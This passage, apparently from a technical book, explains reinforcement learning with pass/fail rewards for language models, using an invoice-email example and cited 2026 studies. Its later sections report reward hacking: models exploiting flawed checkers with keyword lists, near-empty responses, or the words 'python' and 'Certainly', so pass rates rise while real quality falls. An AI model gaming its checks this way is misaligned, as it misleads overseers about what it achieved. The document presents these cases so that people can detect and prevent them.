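If the success rate is zero on the full task and near 100% on the easy ones, GRPO has almost nothing left to learn from. Under the theory by Huang and colleagues, a late breakthrough is still possible, since rare mistakes on easy tasks can still improve the model's skills. But at a success rate of 99.9%, only about one in 125 groups of eight outputs contains such a mistake, so the breakthrough could take a very long time.

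That time is better spent reading some of the failed full emails. If they end after meeting three requirements, the model has probably learned that short emails are enough, and tasks with five or seven requirements should help. If they include every fact but run to 150 words, the easier tasks need tighter word limits.

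## Starting the model partway through a good answer

The customer can also keep all ten requirements and write the start of the email for the model. Suppose a clerk writes an opening with the subject line, the greeting, the invoice date, the purchase order number and both quantities, which meets the first six requirements. The model still has to give the total, ask for a corrected invoice by the deadline, keep to the word limit and sign off with a name and telephone number. If it meets each of these half the time, one email in 16 passes, compared with one in 1,024 without the opening. About 40% of groups of eight emails then contain at least one that passes, compared with 0.8%.

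The finished model will have to write its own opening. At first, only one in 64 of its openings meets all six requirements. Suppose guided practice teaches it to successfully complete an answer from a good opening 90% of the time, whether the clerk or the model wrote that opening. Its success rate on the full task is then 0.9/64, or 1.4%, which is about 14 times the original rate, even though its openings are no better than before. Ordinary training can then improve the openings, because about 11% of groups of eight attempts contain a pass.

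*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a condition for when help is worthwhile after an all-fail group. Guided attempts are more likely to find a success than the same number of extra unguided ones if their success rate is higher than p. Almost any good opening meets this condition, including one that leaves the model only the telephone number to write. Finding a success is therefore easier than getting the skill to carry over to emails the model starts by itself.

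### How POPE chooses an opening

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), the method that Qu and colleagues developed, takes its openings from human solutions to the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. It has three steps:

1. The researchers cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and let the base model continue from each. They keep the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
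2. They add this opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and build on it.
3. They run GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts.

The opening of the answer goes in the prompt, so the model never trains to reproduce it. This avoids the damage that imitating full human solutions caused in the same study.

For the invoice task, the customer could cut a clerk's email after each fact and have the model finish each opening 64 times. An opening that meets only four requirements would then have a 63% chance of leading to at least one passing email. Shorter openings are better because they leave more of the email for the model to write.

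### Why the skill might carry over

Qu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the 1.4% calculation. The model can reach the answer fairly often from some partial solutions, and guided training makes it better at doing so. An unguided attempt then only has to reach a similar point, instead of finding the whole solution by luck.

Qu and colleagues add that models trained to reason at length often go back over earlier steps. When a model rechecks the supplied opening, it practices reasoning close to the start of the problem, which it could plausibly produce without help. To test this, they changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating or paraphrasing the opening. The model then did better on guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

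An email contains no backtracking. A model that writes it straight out doesn't need to restate the purchase order number from the clerk's opening, so if this explanation is right, transfer should be weaker. Letting the model list the facts before it writes might help.

### What guidance added

The table compares training with and without guidance. HMMT is a mathematics contest that is usually harder than AIME. All the figures are for problems where the model was not given the opening of an answer.

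| Training problems | Guidance | pass@16, hard set | Success rate, AIME 2025 | Success rate, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | No | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard | Yes | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | No | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | Yes | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

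On the hard problems alone, guidance raised pass@16 by about ten percentage points. The average success rate rose much less, from 13.6% to 15.5%, so guidance mainly spread successes over more problems. These were the training problems, so the contests are a better test of general skill.

Adding easy problems lowered the success rate on the hard set, and guidance removed most of that drop. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mix, the average rate there was 14.0% with guidance and 2.2% without it.

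The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 58% on AIME contest problems, compared with 48% for the base model. The 58% comes from training with 256 easy problems, and the same training without guidance reached 57%, so the easy problems account for nearly all of the improvement. The HMMT result for hard problems alone, a rise from 31.0% to 37.8%, is better evidence for guidance.

### Reusing old successes

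Openings can also come from a model's own past successes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrefixRL, in which the base model attempts each problem until it succeeds. The method cuts the successful attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make three openings. Training then uses the original problem together with three versions that start from these openings, and the supplied tokens again contribute nothing to the update.

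The PrefixRL experiments used 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to reason at length, had failed in 512 attempts. The strongest alternative was supervised fine-tuning on the same successful attempts that PrefixRL used, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as this alternative with about half the compute, including the compute for the initial search. With equal compute, its final accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

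The improvement extended to new problems. Llama's success rate on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and PrefixRL's lead grew from 18 points at pass@8 to 28 points at pass@64. If training had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the lead should have shrunk as the number of attempts rose.

Openings from Qwen worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own. A customer could therefore take a passing email from a stronger model and cut it into openings. Without a stronger model, the customer still has to sample the weak model repeatedly until it produces a first success.

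Setlur and colleagues also prove that any policy that is best on the mixture of guided and original problems is also best on the original ones, provided the openings come from correct attempts and the model can represent a policy that produces them. So in theory, the openings never have to be removed. As with partial credit, a model in training may still fall short of the best policy.

Another result is that, in the worst case, the number of attempts ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the output, while PrefixRL avoids this by learning the task backwards. For the invoice email, training could start with openings that meet nine requirements, where half the attempts pass. Once the model had mastered the last requirement, it could move to openings that meet eight, and again about half would pass. The total work would grow roughly in proportion to the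 number of requirements, instead of doubling with each one.

### A different explanation for the transfer

Setlur and colleagues found that training only on guided problems eventually improved results on the original problems. The improvement took longer when all the openings were very long, but it was measurable after 800 steps.

Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining a learned ending to a new beginning can explain this. On one problem, many of the supplied openings used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. During training the model gradually dropped that theorem and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of its continuations. The same shift occurred when the model was given no opening. The researchers conclude that the same parameters produce the beginning and the end of an answer, so learning to continue well also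 changes how the model begins.

If they are right, guided training could improve an email's opening even though emails contain no backtracking. The evidence on both sides is weak. Setlur and colleagues tracked strategies on only two problems, and when Qu and colleagues altered the instruction, they may have changed more than how often the model backtracked.

### Editing a failed attempt toward a known answer

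Failed attempts can also be a starting point. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, edit the beginning of a failed attempt until the model can finish it correctly. The model's parameters stay fixed while the program adjusts the token embeddings of the first 80% of the attempt to minimise

log P(failed ending) - log P(correct answer) - 0.1 × log P(original beginning)

Minimising this makes the failed ending less likely and the correct answer more likely, while the last term keeps the text close to ordinary language. Each of the ten steps moves every embedding slightly toward a real token's embedding. The model then writes a new ending. If the answer is correct, the program converts the edited beginning back into tokens and adds the whole attempt to the group.

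Guo and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that a model had failed 32 times. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the edit produced at least one correct attempt on about 40% of them. Some of these problems would probably have yielded a success with more sampling, so the comparison with larger groups is important:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average pass@32, four benchmarks | Training time |
|---|---|---|
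| Base model | 46.7% | none |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
| GRPO with LatentRevise, groups of 8 | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

The edit therefore did better than doubling the group size and took less time. The advantage over the base model was much smaller for Qwen3-8B-Base, which went from 64.4% to 65.1%. The edits had to stay close to real tokens. Without this limit, the small model's result fell to 26.1%. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that unrestricted edits can encode the answer in numbers that don't correspond to any readable text.

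The method suits problems with a short target answer. In the invoice task, the target could be "$3,400", but this would not help the model include the telephone number. Using a complete correct email as the target would require a demonstration, which the customer could use more directly.

### Adding a success to an all-fail group

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) calculates what happens when a program inserts a correct attempt into an all-fail group. The average update is proportional to the gradient of

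log(p/(1 - p)) - D

where D measures how far the inserted attempts are from the successes the model would write itself. The gradient of the first term is ∇p divided by p(1 - p), which cancels the factor of p that makes ordinary updates so small. The second term pulls the model toward the style of the inserted attempts.

This helps explain why a correct answer in the model's own style is more useful than an expert's solution. The paper's method inserts up to four of the model's correct attempts into a group of eight. It uses the reference solution only if the model has produced no acceptable attempt.

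### Splicing in a short correction

A stronger model can repair a failed attempt without writing a whole new one. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) does this for agents that research questions or fix software over many steps. Its method, SPLICE, takes one attempt from a group in which every attempt failed and gives it to a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The larger model chooses a point in that attempt and writes three alternative continuations from there, each at most about 30% as long as an average attempt.

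The smaller model then takes over and finishes each alternative three times. The program discards alternatives that never lead to a success and trains the smaller model on the rest, giving more weight to those that succeeded more often. In one software task, the first alternative never succeeded, the second succeeded once and got a weight of 0.12, and the third succeeded all three times and got a weight of 0.88.

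Having the smaller model finish the answer keeps only the steps that model can use, which avoids the likely problem with the helper models on Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, SPLICE raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 25.7%, compared with 15.9% for GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on complete solutions followed by GRPO reached 24.4%. For the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, SPLICE scored 61.2% and GRPO 58.4%. Of the training tasks that Qwen3-8B initially failed, it solved 18.9% after SPLICE and 8.1% after GRPO.

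The success rate fell to 22.3% when the larger model also finished the attempts and the smaller model trained on those endings, even though the larger model did about four times as much work.

Three trials per alternative can miss a useful correction. Suppose a failed invoice email meets the first six requirements but gives the wrong total, and the stronger model replaces the total with "$3,400". The weak model still has three requirements to meet, so it passes one time in eight. All three trials then fail 67% of the time, and the program discards a good correction. More trials would reduce this error but take more compute. Software agents also need a way to restore an earlier state of the code they are editing, whereas a model can restart an email from any word.

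### Learning from written criticism

A score of 0 doesn't show what to change, but a comment such as "The telephone number is missing, and the total should be $3,400" does. The invoice checker already tests each requirement separately, so it could produce such comments automatically.

Suppose the model gets this comment and writes a second email. If it corrects 80% of the faults and keeps 95% of what was right, the second email has an 87.5% chance of meeting each requirement. About 26% of the revised emails then pass, compared with 0.1% of the first attempts. The finished model won't get comments, so training has to improve its first attempts as well.

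Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, propose two ways to do this. One trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original prompt, using the advantage

score of the revised answer - average score of the first attempts

If eight first emails fail and their revisions all pass, each revision has an advantage of 1. Comparing the revisions only with each other would give each an advantage of zero. The other method trains the model to predict the criticism, so the model can learn from a failed email even when the revision also fails.

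The model being trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. All results below are for first attempts, without criticism. A language model scored the stories from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Binary Matrix puzzles | Knights and Knaves puzzles | Stories (LitBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1% | 5.8% | 4.20 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 12.5% | 37.3% | 6.83 |
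| GRPO, two attempts with criticism | 95.0% | 35.2% | 6.41 |
| Learning from revisions | 97.6% | 80.2% | 8.80 |
| Predicting criticism | 97.8% | 88.0% | 8.40 |

The model started with about the same success rate on the Binary Matrix puzzles as on the invoice email. Ordinary GRPO with criticism and a second attempt already reached 95% on these puzzles, so the new methods added little. On Knights and Knaves, they accounted for most of the improvement. When Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with only a statement that the answer was right or wrong, learning from revisions worked less well, so the content of the criticism was useful.

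The story scores may partly reflect the judge's taste. WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing, is a stricter test because the models had trained only on stories. Learning from revisions scored 6.71 on it, against 5.92 for one-attempt GRPO. In all these experiments, some of the benefit may come from a strong critic supplying parts of the answer. Song and colleagues also warn that real feedback can be noisy or subjective.

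### Rereading an attempt after criticism

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use criticism without asking for a second attempt. Their method, SDPO, adds the feedback to the prompt and recalculates the model's probabilities for each token of the original attempt. The advantage of a possible next token is

log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

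Suppose that after the sender's name, the model starts a phone number 2% of the time and otherwise ends the email. With the comment about the missing number in the prompt, it starts one 80% of the time. Starting the number then has an advantage of 3.7, and ending the email has an advantage of -1.6. The update therefore acts at the point where the email went wrong, even if every email in the group failed.

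To test whether SDPO can learn before any success, Hübotter and colleagues used nine programming questions on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept adding feedback. Showing the model feedback on one attempt was rarely enough, because its initial success rate with feedback was zero on 78% of the hard questions. The sample is small, and it includes only questions that at least one of the three methods solved.

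SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It did better than GRPO with Qwen3-8B but worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This is a concern for the invoice task, which assumes a weak model. Hübotter and colleagues did not test SDPO on open-ended writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this kind of training can settle on a suboptimal policy, so the pass/fail score should stay in the training.

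### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What the invoice customer could use |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | A correct solution to each hard prompt | A clerk's email |
| PrefixRL | One earlier success per prompt, from any model | A passing email from a stronger model |
| LatentRevise | A short correct answer and access to the model's embeddings | The total, but no single answer for the whole email |
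| SPLICE | A stronger model and a way to resume a failed attempt | A stronger model that rewrites a sentence or two |
| Song and colleagues' methods | A critic and a model that can use criticism | The checker's list of unmet requirements |
| SDPO | Informative feedback and a model that can interpret it | The same list |

The customer should try the checker's list first because it is the cheapest of these options. If the weak model cannot act on comments, openings from a clerk's email are a good second choice, since the model only has to continue a text.

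Some tasks offer none of this help. The strongest available model may be working on a problem nobody has solved, with a checker that returns only pass or fail. It can still sample more attempts, look for novel ones, practice on easier problems or learn from its own failures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts, four of which used up their 8,192 tokens without running the code interpreter. A copy of the model that is shown what went wrong then guides the training. This could teach the model to run the interpreter sooner, but if the failures contain no clue to the missing idea, the model still has to find it by chance.

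## Checking what the model has learned

Partial credit, easier tasks and ready-made openings all raise the training reward, but the customer's real prompts contain none of them. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The customer therefore needs tests that are separate from the training reward, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

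### Scoring new invoices without help

The easiest test is to score the model on invoices it has not trained on, with the original prompt, all ten requirements and the pass/fail check. The test should use the sampling settings the customer will use and include awkward cases, such as a supplier with a very long name.

At a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points for a test on 500 invoices and about 10 for a test on 36. One of Verma's 36-sample tests gave a different ranking when it was expanded to 500 samples. The customer should also choose among saved copies of the model using different invoices from those in the test, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

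### Comparing many attempts with the base model's

The next test compares the trained model's pass@1 and pass@k with the base model's on the same invoices. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a common pattern. GRPO training raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.9% to 37.3%, but pass@256 fell from 70.5% to 64.1%. The model had become more reliable on many problems but had lost the ability to solve some others.

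Pass@k can fall because the model has stopped solving some problems altogether, rather than because it finds fewer ways to solve each one. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with a single correct path each, and saw this happen. The customer should therefore look at the results for each invoice. If pass@1 is 60% and pass@128 is 61%, the model passes nearly every time on about 60% of invoices and almost never on the rest, and the invoices it fails on may have something in common.

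A base model can match almost any trained model if k is large enough. With a success rate of 1/1024, for example, a base model has a pass@1,024 of 63% and a pass@5,000 of over 99%. A k of 8 or 128 is closer to the number of outputs a customer might generate for one invoice.

### Reading the emails that passed

Both of these tests use the check, so they can't find a flaw in it. Somebody has to read a sample of the emails that pass. If a clerk reads 50 at random and finds nothing wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6% for the share of bad emails among the passes. The clerk should also read some emails for invoices that the base model failed and the trained model passes, since those show what training has changed.

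For larger samples, the customer can use a language model as a grader, provided it played no part in training. The grader needs to be tested on bad emails as well as good ones. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for drafting documents, compared several such graders with human annotators on 305 judgments, in 78 of which the annotators had found the requirement unmet. The best grader, Gemma-4-31B, accepted 68 of those 78 when it saw the whole request and the whole document, and 45 when it saw only the relevant passage and one requirement. Its overall agreement with the annotators in the second setting was 83%, but that figure overstates how well it detects failures, because most of the responses were good.

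### Accidental success

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that succeeds for the right reason and one that succeeds by accident. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to follow written directions, such as "Right, Up, Up, Right", through a maze it cannot see. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Some sequences of moves reach the goal without following the directions, and an agent that learns from them will probably fail when the directions change.

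Their remedy was a second, learned reward that scores features of the agent's behaviour. They adjusted it so that the trained agent would do well on held-out examples. The method improved on the best earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two benchmarks of questions about tables, where a faulty query can return the right answer by luck.

Accidental passes, like a judge's mistakes, do more damage when real successes are rare. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task whose answer is a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, and a faulty check that tests only the last two. A random guess passes this check one time in four but is correct only one time in 4,096, so only one in 1,024 of the guesses that pass is correct.

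The invoice check could have a similar fault. To test the eighth requirement, the program might search for the words "corrected invoice" and the deadline, without testing whether the email asks for anything. A bare list of names, numbers and phrases would then pass. If the base model writes such a list in 0.1% of attempts and a proper email that passes in 0.05%, two thirds of the first rewards would go to lists.

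That early lead tends to grow. To see why, imagine that each possible email has a separate parameter that sets its probability. The gradient of the pass rate p with respect to the parameter of a passing email y is

π(y) × (1 - p)

so the list, which is twice as common, gets twice the push. Suppose there is just one list and one proper email that pass, and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over failures. If training follows the exact gradient, the proper email has fallen to about 0.01% by the time the list makes up 90% of the output. A lead of two to one has become about 9,000 to one. A real language model shares its parameters between emails, so practice on lists might also help it write proper emails with the right facts. But the reward gives it no reason to prefer them.

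### Cases in language models

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with requirements on wording and format. A response received a reward of 1 if it met every requirement and 1/256 if it did not, so the reward was practically pass/fail. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum. Over 390 steps, the median length of responses to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 18. Some responses contained little more than the words the check required.

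The same model did not shorten its responses this way when trained on a different set, where most of the reward depended on content. The two sets also had different prompts, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured the loss of quality more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They trained five model configurations with requirements checked by a program, and had a separate language model rate how well each response answered the request. The average share of test prompts passed rose from 27% to 45%, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by about two points on prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterward. It also fell by 1.3 points on prompts they had passed all along, so reading only the newly passing responses would miss part of the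 decline.

Even if a checker passes very few wrong answers at the start of training, a model can learn to exploit it until its real success rate collapses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding deliberate faults to a checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number, and their real success rate dropped almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of ordinary calculations, and their success rate levelled off below the rate reached with a correct checker. Random checker errors mostly just slowed training, because the models could not learn to trigger them.

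The reward can also test whether the email serves its purpose. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives a response a reward of 1 only if it meets the listed requirements and a language model judges that it fulfils the intent of the instruction. For the customer's invoice email, this could mean checking whether it requests a correction. Once this judge is part of the reward, the final test needs a different judge.

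### Why one template can take over

A model can lose variety even when the check is perfect. Every passing email earns 1, so a model that always writes the same passing email scores as well as one that writes thousands of different ones. If the list in the earlier calculation were a second good template, the template with the early lead would still replace the other.

One template is enough to meet the ten requirements if it passes on every invoice. But a template with a long, polite opening may fit into 120 words for most suppliers and run over for one with a long name and a long order number. If the model has stopped writing its terse layout, it will fail on that invoice however often it tries. Losing that layout also makes later training harder if the requirements change.

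Pass@k can miss this problem, because a model that reliably uses one template scores 100% for every k. The customer can measure it more directly by generating 100 passing emails for one invoice and counting the different orders in which they present the facts. The customer can then compare this count with the count for 100 passing emails from the base model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

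Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how the penalty for moving away from the base model, which Foster and colleagues also assumed, affects variety when the reward is pass/fail. With π0 and p as before, and r(y) for the reward of email y, training looks for the policy q that maximises

(success rate of q) - β × KL(q, π0)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the base model:

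KL(q, π0) = sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/π0(y)) over all emails y

With β = 0, every policy that always passes is equally good. With any positive β there is exactly one best policy:

π_β(y) = π0(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / (1 - p + p × e^(1/β))

Under the best policy, the probability of every passing email rises by the same factor, as in the coverage calculation. If the base model writes one passing layout three times as often as another, so does the best policy, and no passing layout disappears.

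As β approaches zero, the best policy's probability of failure approaches zero, and its probability of writing each passing email y approaches π0(y)/p. This limit is the base model conditioned on success. The customer could sample from it without training by generating emails from the base model and discarding the failures. Dymetman proves that this policy is closer to the base model than any other policy that always passes, at a distance of log(1/p), which is about 6.9 for p = 1/1024.

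The formula also shows that β is hard to set without knowing p. The success rate of the best policy is

p × e^(1/β) / (1 - p + p × e^(1/β))

For a base model that passes 10% of the time, reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23. The same β would raise the invoice model's pass rate from 0.1% to only about 7%, and that model needs β = 0.11 to reach 90%. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing the target success rate first and calculating β from it.

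### What goes wrong in practice

This ideal policy may be out of reach, because a language model cannot represent every possible distribution over emails. Dymetman gives a small example. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last are the same. Nine of the 27 possible outputs pass, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can't reliably match the first token unless the second depends on the first.

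Training with β = 0.2 put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can write by copying the previous token. Training with β = 0.1 put 97% on 000 alone. The base model conditioned on success would give about 49% to the six passing outputs that the trained model almost never produced. Reducing β gives success more weight relative to closeness to the base model, and the easiest way for this model to succeed nearly every time is to repeat the same token.

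An invoice email has similar long-range dependencies, because whether the telephone number fits at the end depends on how many words the model used at the beginning. A model can solve this problem once by memorising a template, but to write varied emails it must solve the problem each time. Dymetman presents the link to larger models as an unproven prediction. In the tiny example, however, even a model without the handicap collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse, so lowering β in stages may be safer.

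Another option is to swap the two arguments of the KL divergence and minimise the divergence from the conditioned base model to the policy. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own passing emails. It keeps more variety, because the objective heavily penalises the policy for dropping any email in that set. But in the tiny example, the best handicapped policy by this measure passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. A customer who wants both variety and reliability may have to compromise between the two objectives.

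A KL penalty doesn't reliably protect against a flawed check either. Yoon and colleagues tried seven weights (β) for the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B. At β = 0.05, response quality stayed at the base model's level, but the share of test prompts passed rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. With smaller penalties, the model passed more prompts but response quality was lower.

### Rare correct answers

Group size affects variety as well. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a certain rare kind of success. Let τ be the probability that an attempt is a success of this kind. For a group of G attempts, the chance is

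(1 - τ)^G - (p - τ)^G - (1 - p)^G

The first term is the chance that a group contains no success of the rare kind. The other two terms subtract the chance that every attempt is a common success and the chance that every attempt fails, since those groups produce no update.

If a model passes half the time, and 2% of its attempts pass using a terse layout, the chance of an update with no successful terse attempt is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include a terse success. Groups of eight, a common choice, are in the range where this is most likely. When an update reinforces only the common layout, the terse one can lose probability even though it would have passed.

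F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 - share of the group that passed)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group with one pass in eight keeps 94% of its normal update, while one with seven passes keeps 35%. The model therefore spends less effort reinforcing what already works. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
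| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO matched the pass@256 of groups four times as large. Much of its gain of 6.2 percentage points may come from smaller updates, because lowering the learning rate recovered 5.1 of those points. The KL penalty did better on pass@256 but worse on pass@1. The extra factor raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 3.9 points across nine combinations of model and method, so the benefit is fairly consistent.

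The factor is close to 1 when few attempts pass, so it makes little difference early in sparse-reward training. It becomes useful once the invoice model passes regularly, but it cannot restore a layout that the model no longer writes.

### Training with random rewards

A model can pass all these tests and still have improved for reasons unrelated to the check. The constant reward in the translation study was an early control for this. The equivalent for GRPO is a random reward.

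In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-7B's original training on newly generated arithmetic problems. They rewarded responses at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. They prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, since replacing the answer key with any other would not change the probability of any possible training run.

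One copy of OLMo-2 still gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Most of that average came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Results also varied widely across twelve copies from the later stage of OLMo-2's training. Their average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

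The starting model explains part of this. Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later copy on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the later copy gained more on average. The prompt also contributes. When they replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They suggest that training brought out an ability the model already had, but the mechanism is unclear. Training may simply have made the model produce answers more reliably.

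Another copy of the model, from the end of the earlier training stage, gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A control run with random rewards can therefore confirm that the correct reward was useful or cast doubt on it.

For the invoice task, a control run should use the same starting model, prompts and settings as the real run, but reward outputs at random, at the pass rate the real run had at the same step. The customer should do several runs of each kind and compare their averages, not their best results. If half of all control runs improve a great deal, a single control will miss the effect half the time, while five will all miss it only about 3% of the time. A customer who only wants emails that pass can skip the controls, but anyone who wants to claim that the model learned from the check needs them.

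### Symptoms and checks

Verma's book opens with a guide to failures, organized by symptom. When the reward is zero, Verma suggests first checking whether rewards vary within groups and whether the program reads the answer correctly. The table applies the same approach to the invoice task.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays at zero | A broken grader or prompt, or a success rate too low for the length of the run | Grade several correct emails written by hand. If they pass, sample the base model and compare its success rate with the number of attempts planned |
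| The reward levels off at the easy tasks' share | The model passes every easy task and no full one | Record the success rate separately for three, five, seven and ten requirements |
| Partial credit rises but no email passes | The model always leaves out one requirement, or cannot fit all ten into 120 words | Count how often emails meet each requirement, and read those that meet nine |
| Many emails pass, all with one template | Training has concentrated on the first layout that worked | Count the different layouts among 100 passing emails, and test invoices that don't suit the template |
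| Many emails pass but they are very short or odd | The model is exploiting a flaw in the check | Read passing emails from invoices that the base model failed |
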